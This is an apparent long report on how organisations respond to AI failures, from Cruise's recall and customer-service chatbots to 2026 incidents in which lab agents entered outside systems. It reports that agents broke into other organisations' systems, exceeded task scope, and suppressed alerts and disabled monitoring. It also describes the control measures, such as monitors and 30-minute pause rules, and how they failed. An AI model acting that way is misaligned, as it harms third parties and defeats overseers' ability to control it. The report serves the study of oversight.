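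The software is harder to trace. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said in January 2024 that Cruise's technology was sound, so GM had a reason to keep it. However, the recall's main repair matters most in a car with nobody at the wheel, because in a driver-assistance system a person can decide whether to move after a collision. The repair would matter again in any GM car that could pull over by itself while its driver wasn't paying attention.

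Kenner's veto and the stricter approval of accident reports would not transfer with the code. GM would have had to adopt them for its own products and give someone the authority to use them. The agreement with prosecutors could eventually help outsiders find out whether GM did, because it requires annual compliance reports during its three-year term, which ends in November 2027. But those reports go to the U.S. Attorney's Office, and they would contain little about driving if Cruise had no cars on the road.

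### Why the overhaul has no result at stage 4

Cruise announced its main changes and put many of them into use, but it is doubtful that the most interesting ones reached even the third stage, still being in use after a year. Kenner had been in his job about ten months when GM withdrew its funding. Cruise installed the recall software on its supervised test fleet in November 2023, but parked that fleet within weeks and didn't announce its return until May 2024.

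The next test of the car would have been another collision that left a person near or underneath it, with no human on board to intervene. Cruise estimated that such a crash would happen at most once in ten million miles even with the old software, so a few months of supervised driving was very unlikely to include one. Another serious accident, with facts that Cruise would rather not volunteer, would have been the next test of the company itself.

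Cruise also made progress in smaller ways. It amended four other crash reports to add missing details. In August 2024, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into a different fault, unexpected hard braking, partly because Cruise's data showed fewer incidents after software updates, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

NHTSA opened the pedestrian investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around people in the road, but closing it did not show that they were, either. The agency closed the case with the recall, which dealt with what a car does after a collision, and by then no Cruise cars were left to observe.

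Kenner's veto was also easy to respect in the spring of 2024. California had not restored Cruise's permits, GM wanted a slower pace and regulators were watching closely, so few people had much to gain by overruling him. The veto would have been harder to respect when Cruise wanted to take the human drivers out again, because its rival Waymo was already ahead and GM was waiting for a return on more than $10 billion.

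## What did companies do when their customer-service chatbots failed?

A company that buys a chatbot for its support page can usually change only what surrounds the model, or switch the bot off, whereas Cruise could rewrite the software that drove its cars. Organizations that use chatbots have tried most of the possible responses since 2022. One charity withdrew its bot within a day, while New York City kept a faulty one online for about 22 months after journalists exposed it.

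### What a deployer can change

A modern support bot typically works much as Bing Chat did, but searches the company's own help pages instead of the web. The deployer controls those pages and the model's standing instructions, so it has several options:

- It can rewrite the instructions. This is quick, but a persistent user may talk the model out of following them.
- It can correct the sources. If two help pages disagree about refunds, the bot may repeat either one.
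- It can narrow the topics that the bot will discuss.
- It can pass certain questions, such as complaints, to staff.
- It can change supplier, or require the supplier to give notice before updating the bot.
- It can switch the bot off.

Older bots choose from prewritten replies, so a company can correct a wrong answer by editing a sentence.

### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page linked in its reply said the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the reduction six days after the death.

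According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but not the refund, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and said it amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Retellings such as the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) attribute his phrase to the airline.

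To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada's best argument was that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. On 14 February 2024, he ruled that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

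The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The order only required Air Canada to pay, so the airline could have complied without changing the chatbot.

That same month, Ars Technica found that the chatbot appeared to be disabled. Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling and considered the matter closed. The airline seems to have promised to update the chatbot and then suspended it a year later, which would explain why studies of AI incidents give differing accounts.

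Rivers did not say whether Air Canada had since made the update. The airline never told him what kind of bot it was, but the bad advice came before ChatGPT's release, so the bot may well have used prewritten replies. If so, fixing it would have taken a few minutes. It is unclear whether Air Canada later brought the bot back, or what advice a grieving customer would get now.

The award was also too small to have much effect on its own. Suppose a bot misleads 1,000 customers a year, each loses $650, and one in 100 brings a claim and wins. The company would pay $6,500 in damages and keep $643,500 that it should have refunded. Bad publicity was probably a stronger reason to act.

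### Two bots that failed after an update

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) funded a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. The researchers who built it allowed only prewritten responses because they thought AI wasn't ready for these patients. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the bot. It recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week and cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day.

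NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). But NEDA had already passed on a complaint the previous October that Tessa had told a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit, and the wording soon disappeared from the bot. Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, said his company also corrected a generated answer in early 2023. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she didn't know which event he meant.

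There was at least one patch before the public failure, and perhaps two, each dealing with a particular answer. Patching individual answers can work for a scripted bot, but a generative one can give the same bad advice in different wording.

NEDA and Cass still disagree about who allowed the generative feature. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson said NEDA never heard about the change and would have refused it, and NEDA told Cheddar News, in *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, that the arrangement left no opportunity for generative programming. Both accounts suggest that NEDA's controls were weak, since it either agreed to a feature it didn't understand or couldn't tell when its supplier had switched one on. Asking the chatbot a dozen test questions about weight loss every month might have revealed the change.

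Tessa was also hard to replace. NEDA was closing its human helpline after more than 20 years and had been promoting the bot as a resource, so withdrawing Tessa left people with neither. Another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, took over the helpline's old number. According to its *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023), calls now go to the Alliance's own line, which licensed therapists run. In April 2025, NEDA was directing people who wanted to talk to someone to helplines run by partners, including the Alliance.

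The British parcel company DPD had an easier decision, because human operators already worked alongside its bot. In January 2024, a customer who couldn't find his parcel got the bot to swear and write a poem criticising DPD. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, the company blamed a system update from the day before and immediately disabled the AI part of the chat, which it said had worked well for years. DPD was already updating that part, so it presumably meant to restore it, but it is unclear whether it did or with what limits.

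Neither deployer seems to have tested its bot thoroughly after the update that preceded the failure.

### New York City keeps its bot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. The following March, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY found that it told users they could do things that are illegal in the city. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with federal rent vouchers, and shops could refuse cash.

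Fortune (2024) reported that Eric Adams, then the mayor, conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the bot online. The city added a warning not to treat the bot's responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters from THE CITY (2024) tested it again days later, it was still giving false information, including about the new warnings. They also asked one question twice in identical words, and both answers differed drastically from the one a reader had received, so a single correct answer is poor evidence that the bot has been fixed.

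Mayor Eric Adams had promised New York City "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city later improved some of the bot's answers and appeared to limit the questions it would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By January 2026, almost two years after the promise, the most visible change was a longer warning, and visitors had to accept the bot's limitations before they could use it.

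His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the journalists' reports and suggested cutting the bot as a possible saving. The city had removed it by 4 February 2026, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". The reporting led to the withdrawal, but only after the city had elected a new mayor and faced a $12 billion budget gap.

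The city council also sought broader change in 2025, passing a law that requires a new office to assess the algorithms city agencies use and handle complaints about them. The city was due to create the office by June 2026 and budgeted $1.4 million for six staff, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign in July that it existed. Meanwhile, agencies continue to use other AI tools, such as the Microsoft AI that matches residents' photos to the right service request in the city's 311 app.

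### Which changes reduce errors, and which shift the blame?

A simple test of a change is whether it helps customers who never notice it. A corrected answer about bereavement fares helps people who don't know the old answer was wrong. A warning helps only if the customer reads it, believes it and has somewhere else to look. New York's warning mostly shifted the job of checking the law from the city to shopkeepers, who had used the chatbot because the law was hard to check.

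Labels that identify replies as AI-written are more useful than warnings of that kind, but they don't prevent errors either. In April 2025, the support bot at Cursor, an AI coding tool, told a user who kept getting logged out that each subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed, and some customers cancelled. One of Cursor's founders apologised and said the company now labelled AI replies to support emails. The label addresses part of the failure, since the bot had signed its emails "Sam" and customers could easily have taken it for a person, but it doesn't make the bot less likely to invent another policy.

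Limiting the topics a chatbot can discuss reduces errors but makes it somewhat less useful. In December 2023, a user persuaded the chatbot on a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website to agree to sell him a new SUV for one dollar. A chatbot that can only discuss opening hours and the cars in stock can't agree to a price. But if the limits are too tight, the chatbot is no more useful than a list of common questions. It is unclear what limits the dealer kept.

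The Air Canada ruling gives companies a reason to check and correct their bots' answers, but also a reason to protect themselves with better warnings and contract terms. Customers have to show that they reasonably relied on what the bot told them, and a prominent warning could make that harder. Air Canada also cited its contract with passengers but didn't give the tribunal the relevant text, so the tribunal never had to decide whether such terms could have protected the airline.

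Business Law Today recommended that companies adopt internal policies, train their AI tools to be accurate and warn consumers of the tools' limitations, the last of which is by far the easiest.

### Commonwealth Bank reverses its job cuts

Passing a difficult question to a person works only if the company still employs enough people to answer it. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the workplace relations tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

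CBA reversed its job cuts after a review of about three weeks, according to Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. It let the workers choose between their old jobs, other jobs at the bank and redundancy. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* adds that the bank apologised and said it was reviewing its internal processes. This was an AI failure only in a loose sense, because the bank had misjudged how many people it still needed and the bot had not given a widely publicised bad answer.

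A year later, the bank relied on AI much more. Its system sends simple questions to a chatbot and can pass sensitive ones to a human specialist, who gets suggested replies from the AI. The bank says about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel (iTnews, *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*). The figure comes from a case study published by Microsoft, the bank's supplier, and doesn't measure how many of the answers were right.

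In July 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that hundreds of people who handled CommBank's online chats had lost their jobs as AI took over more of the work, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. They worked for Nutun, a South African contractor, so the bank's apology and promised review may never have applied to people like them.

Calling the 2026 job cuts a relapse would be unfair without knowing how the bank decided on them. In 2025 it cut jobs before the bot had reduced the work, but by 2026 the bot may have done so. Waiting times, repeat calls and complaints from before and after the cuts would help settle the question. Steady results would suggest that the bank had learned to measure the work before cutting jobs, while worse results could mean it had only learned to cut jobs that the union was less able to defend.

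### Did other companies learn from these failures?

Air Canada's case was well known, but knowing about it didn't necessarily change anything. Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner whose department worked on MyCity, mentioned the airline's chatbot during a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government," but the MyCity bot still gave illegal advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024) quotes him alongside a founder of the company that helped build the bot, who praised Kim's team for working through concerns without letting them slow the project.

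The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has limited legal force. Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental development because earlier law already dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* expresses doubt that a small claims tribunal will set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

Supplier contracts would be a better place to apply the lessons of NEDA's chatbot failure. They could require the supplier to get written approval before changing how a bot produces its answers, and to repeat the deployer's tests afterwards. Insurers could ask for the same, or charge more where no human takes over difficult questions. But contracts are mostly private, and insurers can't easily set premiums based on awards of $812.

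Some evidence suggests that companies have become more careful about replacing staff. Information Age reports that the payments company Klarna and IBM rehired people after handing their work to AI. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* describes Commonwealth Bank as one of many firms scrapping plans for automated support teams. The bank later expanded its use of AI, which is a good reason to check such claims again after a year.

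In early 2026, the AI agent of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths rambled about its mother. The University of Sydney compared the episode with earlier failures at Air Canada and DPD, which it blamed on companies launching customer-facing AI without adequate oversight. Woolworths had two years of other companies' failures to learn from, but one case can't show that deployers in general learned nothing.

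### How the changes score

| Change | Announced | Put into use | In use a year later | Worked at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's update to the bot | Yes, to Moffatt | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Air Canada's removal of the bot | Unclear | Apparently | Unclear | Unclear |
| Removal of Tessa's snack advice | Unclear | Yes | No, Tessa was gone within eight months | No |
| Withdrawal of Tessa | Yes | Yes, within a day | Apparently | No bot left to test |
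| DPD's switching off of its AI | Yes | Yes, at once | Unclear | Unclear |
| MyCity's warnings | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes, until the bot's removal | No |
| MyCity's narrower topics | Unclear | Apparently | Apparently | Unclear |
| Withdrawal of MyCity | Yes | Yes | Too early to know | No bot left to test |
| Cursor's labels on AI replies | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Unclear | Unclear |
| Commonwealth Bank's kept jobs | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear, as the bank's chat contractor reportedly cut hundreds |

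Companies that deploy AI are less ready to withdraw a product than these cases suggest, since they discontinue something after only about 4% of AI incidents in general. Famous failures put more pressure on a company, and a support bot is easier to give up than a search engine or a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

There is better evidence that MyCity's warnings stayed in place than there is for any other change in the table except Tessa's withdrawal, but the warnings helped users the least. They cost the city almost nothing to keep and gave it a reply to critics, so the administration had little reason to remove them.

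## What have AI laboratories changed since their agents entered outside systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a program in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at all four companies. The best-known case came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

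These agents were in testing or training, so the companies couldn't respond by withdrawing a product. They had to change how they develop models, and outsiders see even less of that than they do of a launch. In early December, none of the changes that followed the July attack was six months old. OpenAI's were tested early, when another of its agents got onto the internet less than five weeks after the company announced them.

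### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

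The July attack was only one reason for OpenAI's August changes. The company had also found early signs that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for each dangerous ability. A model at that level needs stricter security anyway, so we can't attribute every change to the attack.

One change does fit the failure closely. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do.

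The most interesting new rule is OpenAI's procedure for urgent alerts, which go to staff from the safety, security and research teams when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule therefore requires evidence to continue, whereas NASA's managers made engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger while Columbia was in orbit. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's pause as automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves the decision to people, who may hesitate to interrupt an expensive run in the middle of the night.

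The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, so switching it off would free about a sixth of the total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the attack had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing. That was a one-time expense, whereas the monitoring adds to the computing bill on every run, so managers will always have a reason to cut it back.

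Several people who knew OpenAI's safety work well had also recently left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, among others. They may have left for unrelated reasons, but if AI companies lose knowledge when staff leave, as other organisations do, their departure makes the new rules harder to keep. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, nevertheless called the pause a positive sign.

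### A second breach within five weeks

On 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI restarted its largest run. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported that the new requirements were in place and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have been offline reached the internet and contacted another organisation's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other work with its most capable models until 1 October.

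| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped the riskiest uses of its most advanced models in research |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause and the new requirements |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run after a new breach, then paused more widely |
| 28 September | Withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training its most advanced models, without internet access |
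| 16 November | Signed agreements with four outside assessors |

The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, dated the breach to 20 September, but a wire story carried by NDTV gives 2 September. A breach on 2 September would have come only five days after the restart and about three weeks before OpenAI paused its other work. The later date fits better with a pause in late September, and the wire story may have left the zero off "20".

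### Did the August reforms fail?

The September breach can be read as a sign that the August reforms didn't work. OpenAI had said it was isolating its riskier work from the internet, but an agent still got through. According to Business Standard, OpenAI had reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. When it later had other AI agents attack those services, they found weaknesses in almost every one. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

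The reforms may instead have made OpenAI stop sooner. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In September, OpenAI itself discovered the breach, and the agent had gained only brief and limited access. The company then paused more of its work than it had in August, although the incident was much smaller.

These readings concern different changes, and the evidence supports a different conclusion about each. The isolation rules failed their first known test. The readiness to stop probably improved, although the September agent may also have done less damage because it was attempting something less destructive. To judge the monitoring, outsiders would need to know how long the agent was online before someone received an alert, and whether the staff paused the run within their 30 minutes.

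There is also reason to doubt the monitoring. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is unclear whether this happened before or after OpenAI expanded the monitoring in August. A rule that begins with an alert does not take effect if an agent suppresses that alert.

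OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny in September. California's attorney general had announced an investigation that month, and politicians were already talking about the July attack. A company in that position might have paused regardless of its rules. The same decision would be much stronger evidence that the change had lasted if OpenAI made it in a year when nobody was asking about Hugging Face.

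OpenAI next decided to train its most advanced models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. This was simpler than the August rules, and a complete ban, like Google's block on the gorilla label, is easier to check than a set of exceptions. Evidently, the company had either learned something from the September breach that it hadn't learned from the July one, or become willing to accept drawbacks that it wouldn't accept after July.

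### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest public example of OpenAI letting a model's behaviour block a launch, which it promised to do after the flattery episode of April 2025.

OpenAI's decision is better evidence than any written commitment because the company gave up a planned release while its competitors were still launching models. But the decision concerned agents that exceed their instructions, at a time when that failure was in the news, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model for flattering people.

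The withheld model is also evidence that a correction can weaken quickly, and that good results for one model are a poor guide to the next, even within the same family. At the start of September, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI judged that Astra's successor couldn't be trusted to stay within the scope of its tasks.

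### Who checks OpenAI's work?

In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
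- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Assessors' access can include source code, training data and conversations with staff. OpenAI says this work complements its safety cases, which are structured arguments like those Aurora uses for its vehicles. A safety case for a training run would have to set out why the run was safe enough to start. Assessors could then check the argument against the company's records, as NTSB investigators did with Uber's drug-testing policy, but they could do so before anyone was hurt.

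Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, but the terms of its access limit what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which gives readers some protection.

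In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. On 12 September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Two months later, OpenAI cited a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to the stronger version, and OpenAI says longer embedded assessments will follow.

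He also credits OpenAI with acting voluntarily, whereas ITPro thinks political pressure compelled it to act. Both views have some merit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September. It has no legal force, but a company that had just paused its training twice would have found it awkward to refuse. If Apollo started work in November, its four months will end around March 2027. Less than a year after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI will have to decide whether to continue that kind of scrutiny.

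### What Anthropic changed, and what it had already changed

Anthropic's Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests run by an outside firm. A Claude model also took unauthorised actions during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes three main responses.

| Response to the incidents | Position on 31 August |
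|---|---|
| Halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Both had resumed under new rules |
| Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks | Most training had resumed, but some environments awaited manual review or better monitoring |
| Asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to stricter practices | In use for the evaluations that had resumed |

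The third response could last longest because Anthropic controls who gets its unreleased models and can make access depend on following the rules. NEDA had much less control over the supplier of its chatbot.

Anthropic's largest commitment of staff began in April, before the July disclosures. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, because Anthropic thought that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these moves alongside the training pauses, but they were not a response to the disclosures. The moves were temporary, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

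Anthropic put more people on security in the spring, but it concedes that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which is where Claude got into other organisations' systems. The extra staff didn't help much because their work didn't cover evaluations.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on people being willing to believe inconvenient warnings, and another part of Anthropic's spring work suggests how that might fail. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, which staff had to fix before using those environments again. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

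### Anthropic's delay at the end of November

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, beginning the first stage in January 2027 instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects.

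*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no particular incident or security concern had prompted the delay. By his account, the delay doesn't count as a post-incident change. It followed four months of public alarm about such incidents, so they probably influenced it, but Anthropic had been moving people to security before the incidents became public.

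The timing makes the decision more impressive. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, after raising a record $81 billion, and investors don't usually welcome news of a product delay within two weeks of a listing. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Still, a delay is temporary, and by January attention may have moved on.

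A smaller measure may better show whether changes last. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. Staff will have to apply that rule to every new model, including any they badly want to start using. If Anthropic published the dates of each wait, outsiders could check whether staff had followed the rule.

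### Meta and Google

Much less public information is available about what Meta and Google changed in their testing. Meta said in August that its Muse model had entered another company's systems after a misconfiguration during tests by Irregular, an AI security firm. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cyber test in May. Both companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, but signing it amounts only to announcing a change.

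Meta may benefit from Anthropic's changes. ITPro has linked Irregular to misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Applying Anthropic's stricter practices to all of Irregular's clients could protect the other laboratories too. If Irregular applies them only where a client insists, the same mistake could happen again at a different laboratory.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its development and testing of AI models. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it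 had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

No court has tested these allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem since July. Several laboratories did have similar incidents, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

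The suit came on the same day OpenAI signed its agreements with the assessors. It is unlikely to have caused them, because agreements with four organisations take time to negotiate. The state's investigation could have influenced them, since it had been under way since September.

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the July attack. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. The state's request for court orders to change those practices matters most to whether the changes last. If California wins the orders, a judge could enforce changes that OpenAI can now reverse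 by itself.

### Which changes can the companies drop?

| Change | Who could end or relax it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring and 30-minute rule | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's ban on internet access in training | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's outside assessments | OpenAI, once the agreements expire |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic |
| The White House Accord | Any company that signed it |
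| Court orders against OpenAI, if California wins them | A court |

A company can easily end a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did earlier in 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for developing dangerous models, had included a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

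The policy had always allowed for revision, and Anthropic had warned in it that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't make similar ones. Supporters of the rewrite at Anthropic also thought that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and they valued the new version's regular risk reports and move towards outside review. But many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic dropped it after deciding that keeping it unilaterally was a mistake.

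Anthropic paused some of its training within months of dropping the pledge, so it was still willing to stop without one. But outsiders no longer had a published condition they could use to argue that Anthropic had to stop, or had restarted too early. The company made this summer's decisions case by case, and a future management could decide differently without breaking any promise.

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, with developers proving that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. According to Ziua News' *OpenAI propune limite pentru dezvoltarea superinteligenței artificiale* (2026), OpenAI wants common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Such rules would make pauses easier to sustain, but they are only a proposal so far, and OpenAI can make its own limits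 more precise without its rivals' agreement. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company's most advanced models will train offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

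## Do public failures make AI developers more careful or more secretive?

After a public failure, a developer can avoid the next embarrassment by preventing the fault, keeping outsiders from learning about it, or both.

Publicity has sometimes made companies more careful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a study in which AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public. In both cases, someone outside the company decided that the information would be disclosed, whereas most AI developers can still decide that for themselves.

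### When does silence pay?

A company gains from hiding a failure if it would lose more by disclosing it than the loss from being found out multiplied by the chance of being found out. Suppose disclosure would cost the company $10 million, mostly in lost customers, and being found out would cost $40 million, because the company would also look dishonest. The company then gains from hiding the failure if the chance of discovery is below 25%, since a quarter of $40 million is $10 million.

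A public failure can shift this calculation towards disclosure or silence. Journalists and regulators watch the company more closely afterwards, so a concealed problem is more likely to be discovered, which favours disclosure. But a second admission may hurt the company more than the first. If the harm from admitting a problem is 20 instead of 10, the company is better off staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%.

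The chance of discovery depends heavily on the kind of failure. An agent that breaks into another company's computers leaves traces in records its developer doesn't control. If three outsiders each have an independent 10% chance of noticing, there is a 27% chance that at least one will, which is enough to make disclosure the better choice in the first example. A chatbot that is slightly worse at handling distressed users may leave no evidence that any one outsider would recognise.

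This calculation leaves out conscience and treats a company as one person. An engineer may keep quiet to protect their job even when speaking up would help the company.

### What companies tell their investors

US-listed companies can be liable for misleading statements in the risk disclosures they file for investors. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to test how open companies are about AI. They collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and had Anthropic's Claude models sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk. They could compare 1,901 of the incidents with filings from both before and after.

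| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

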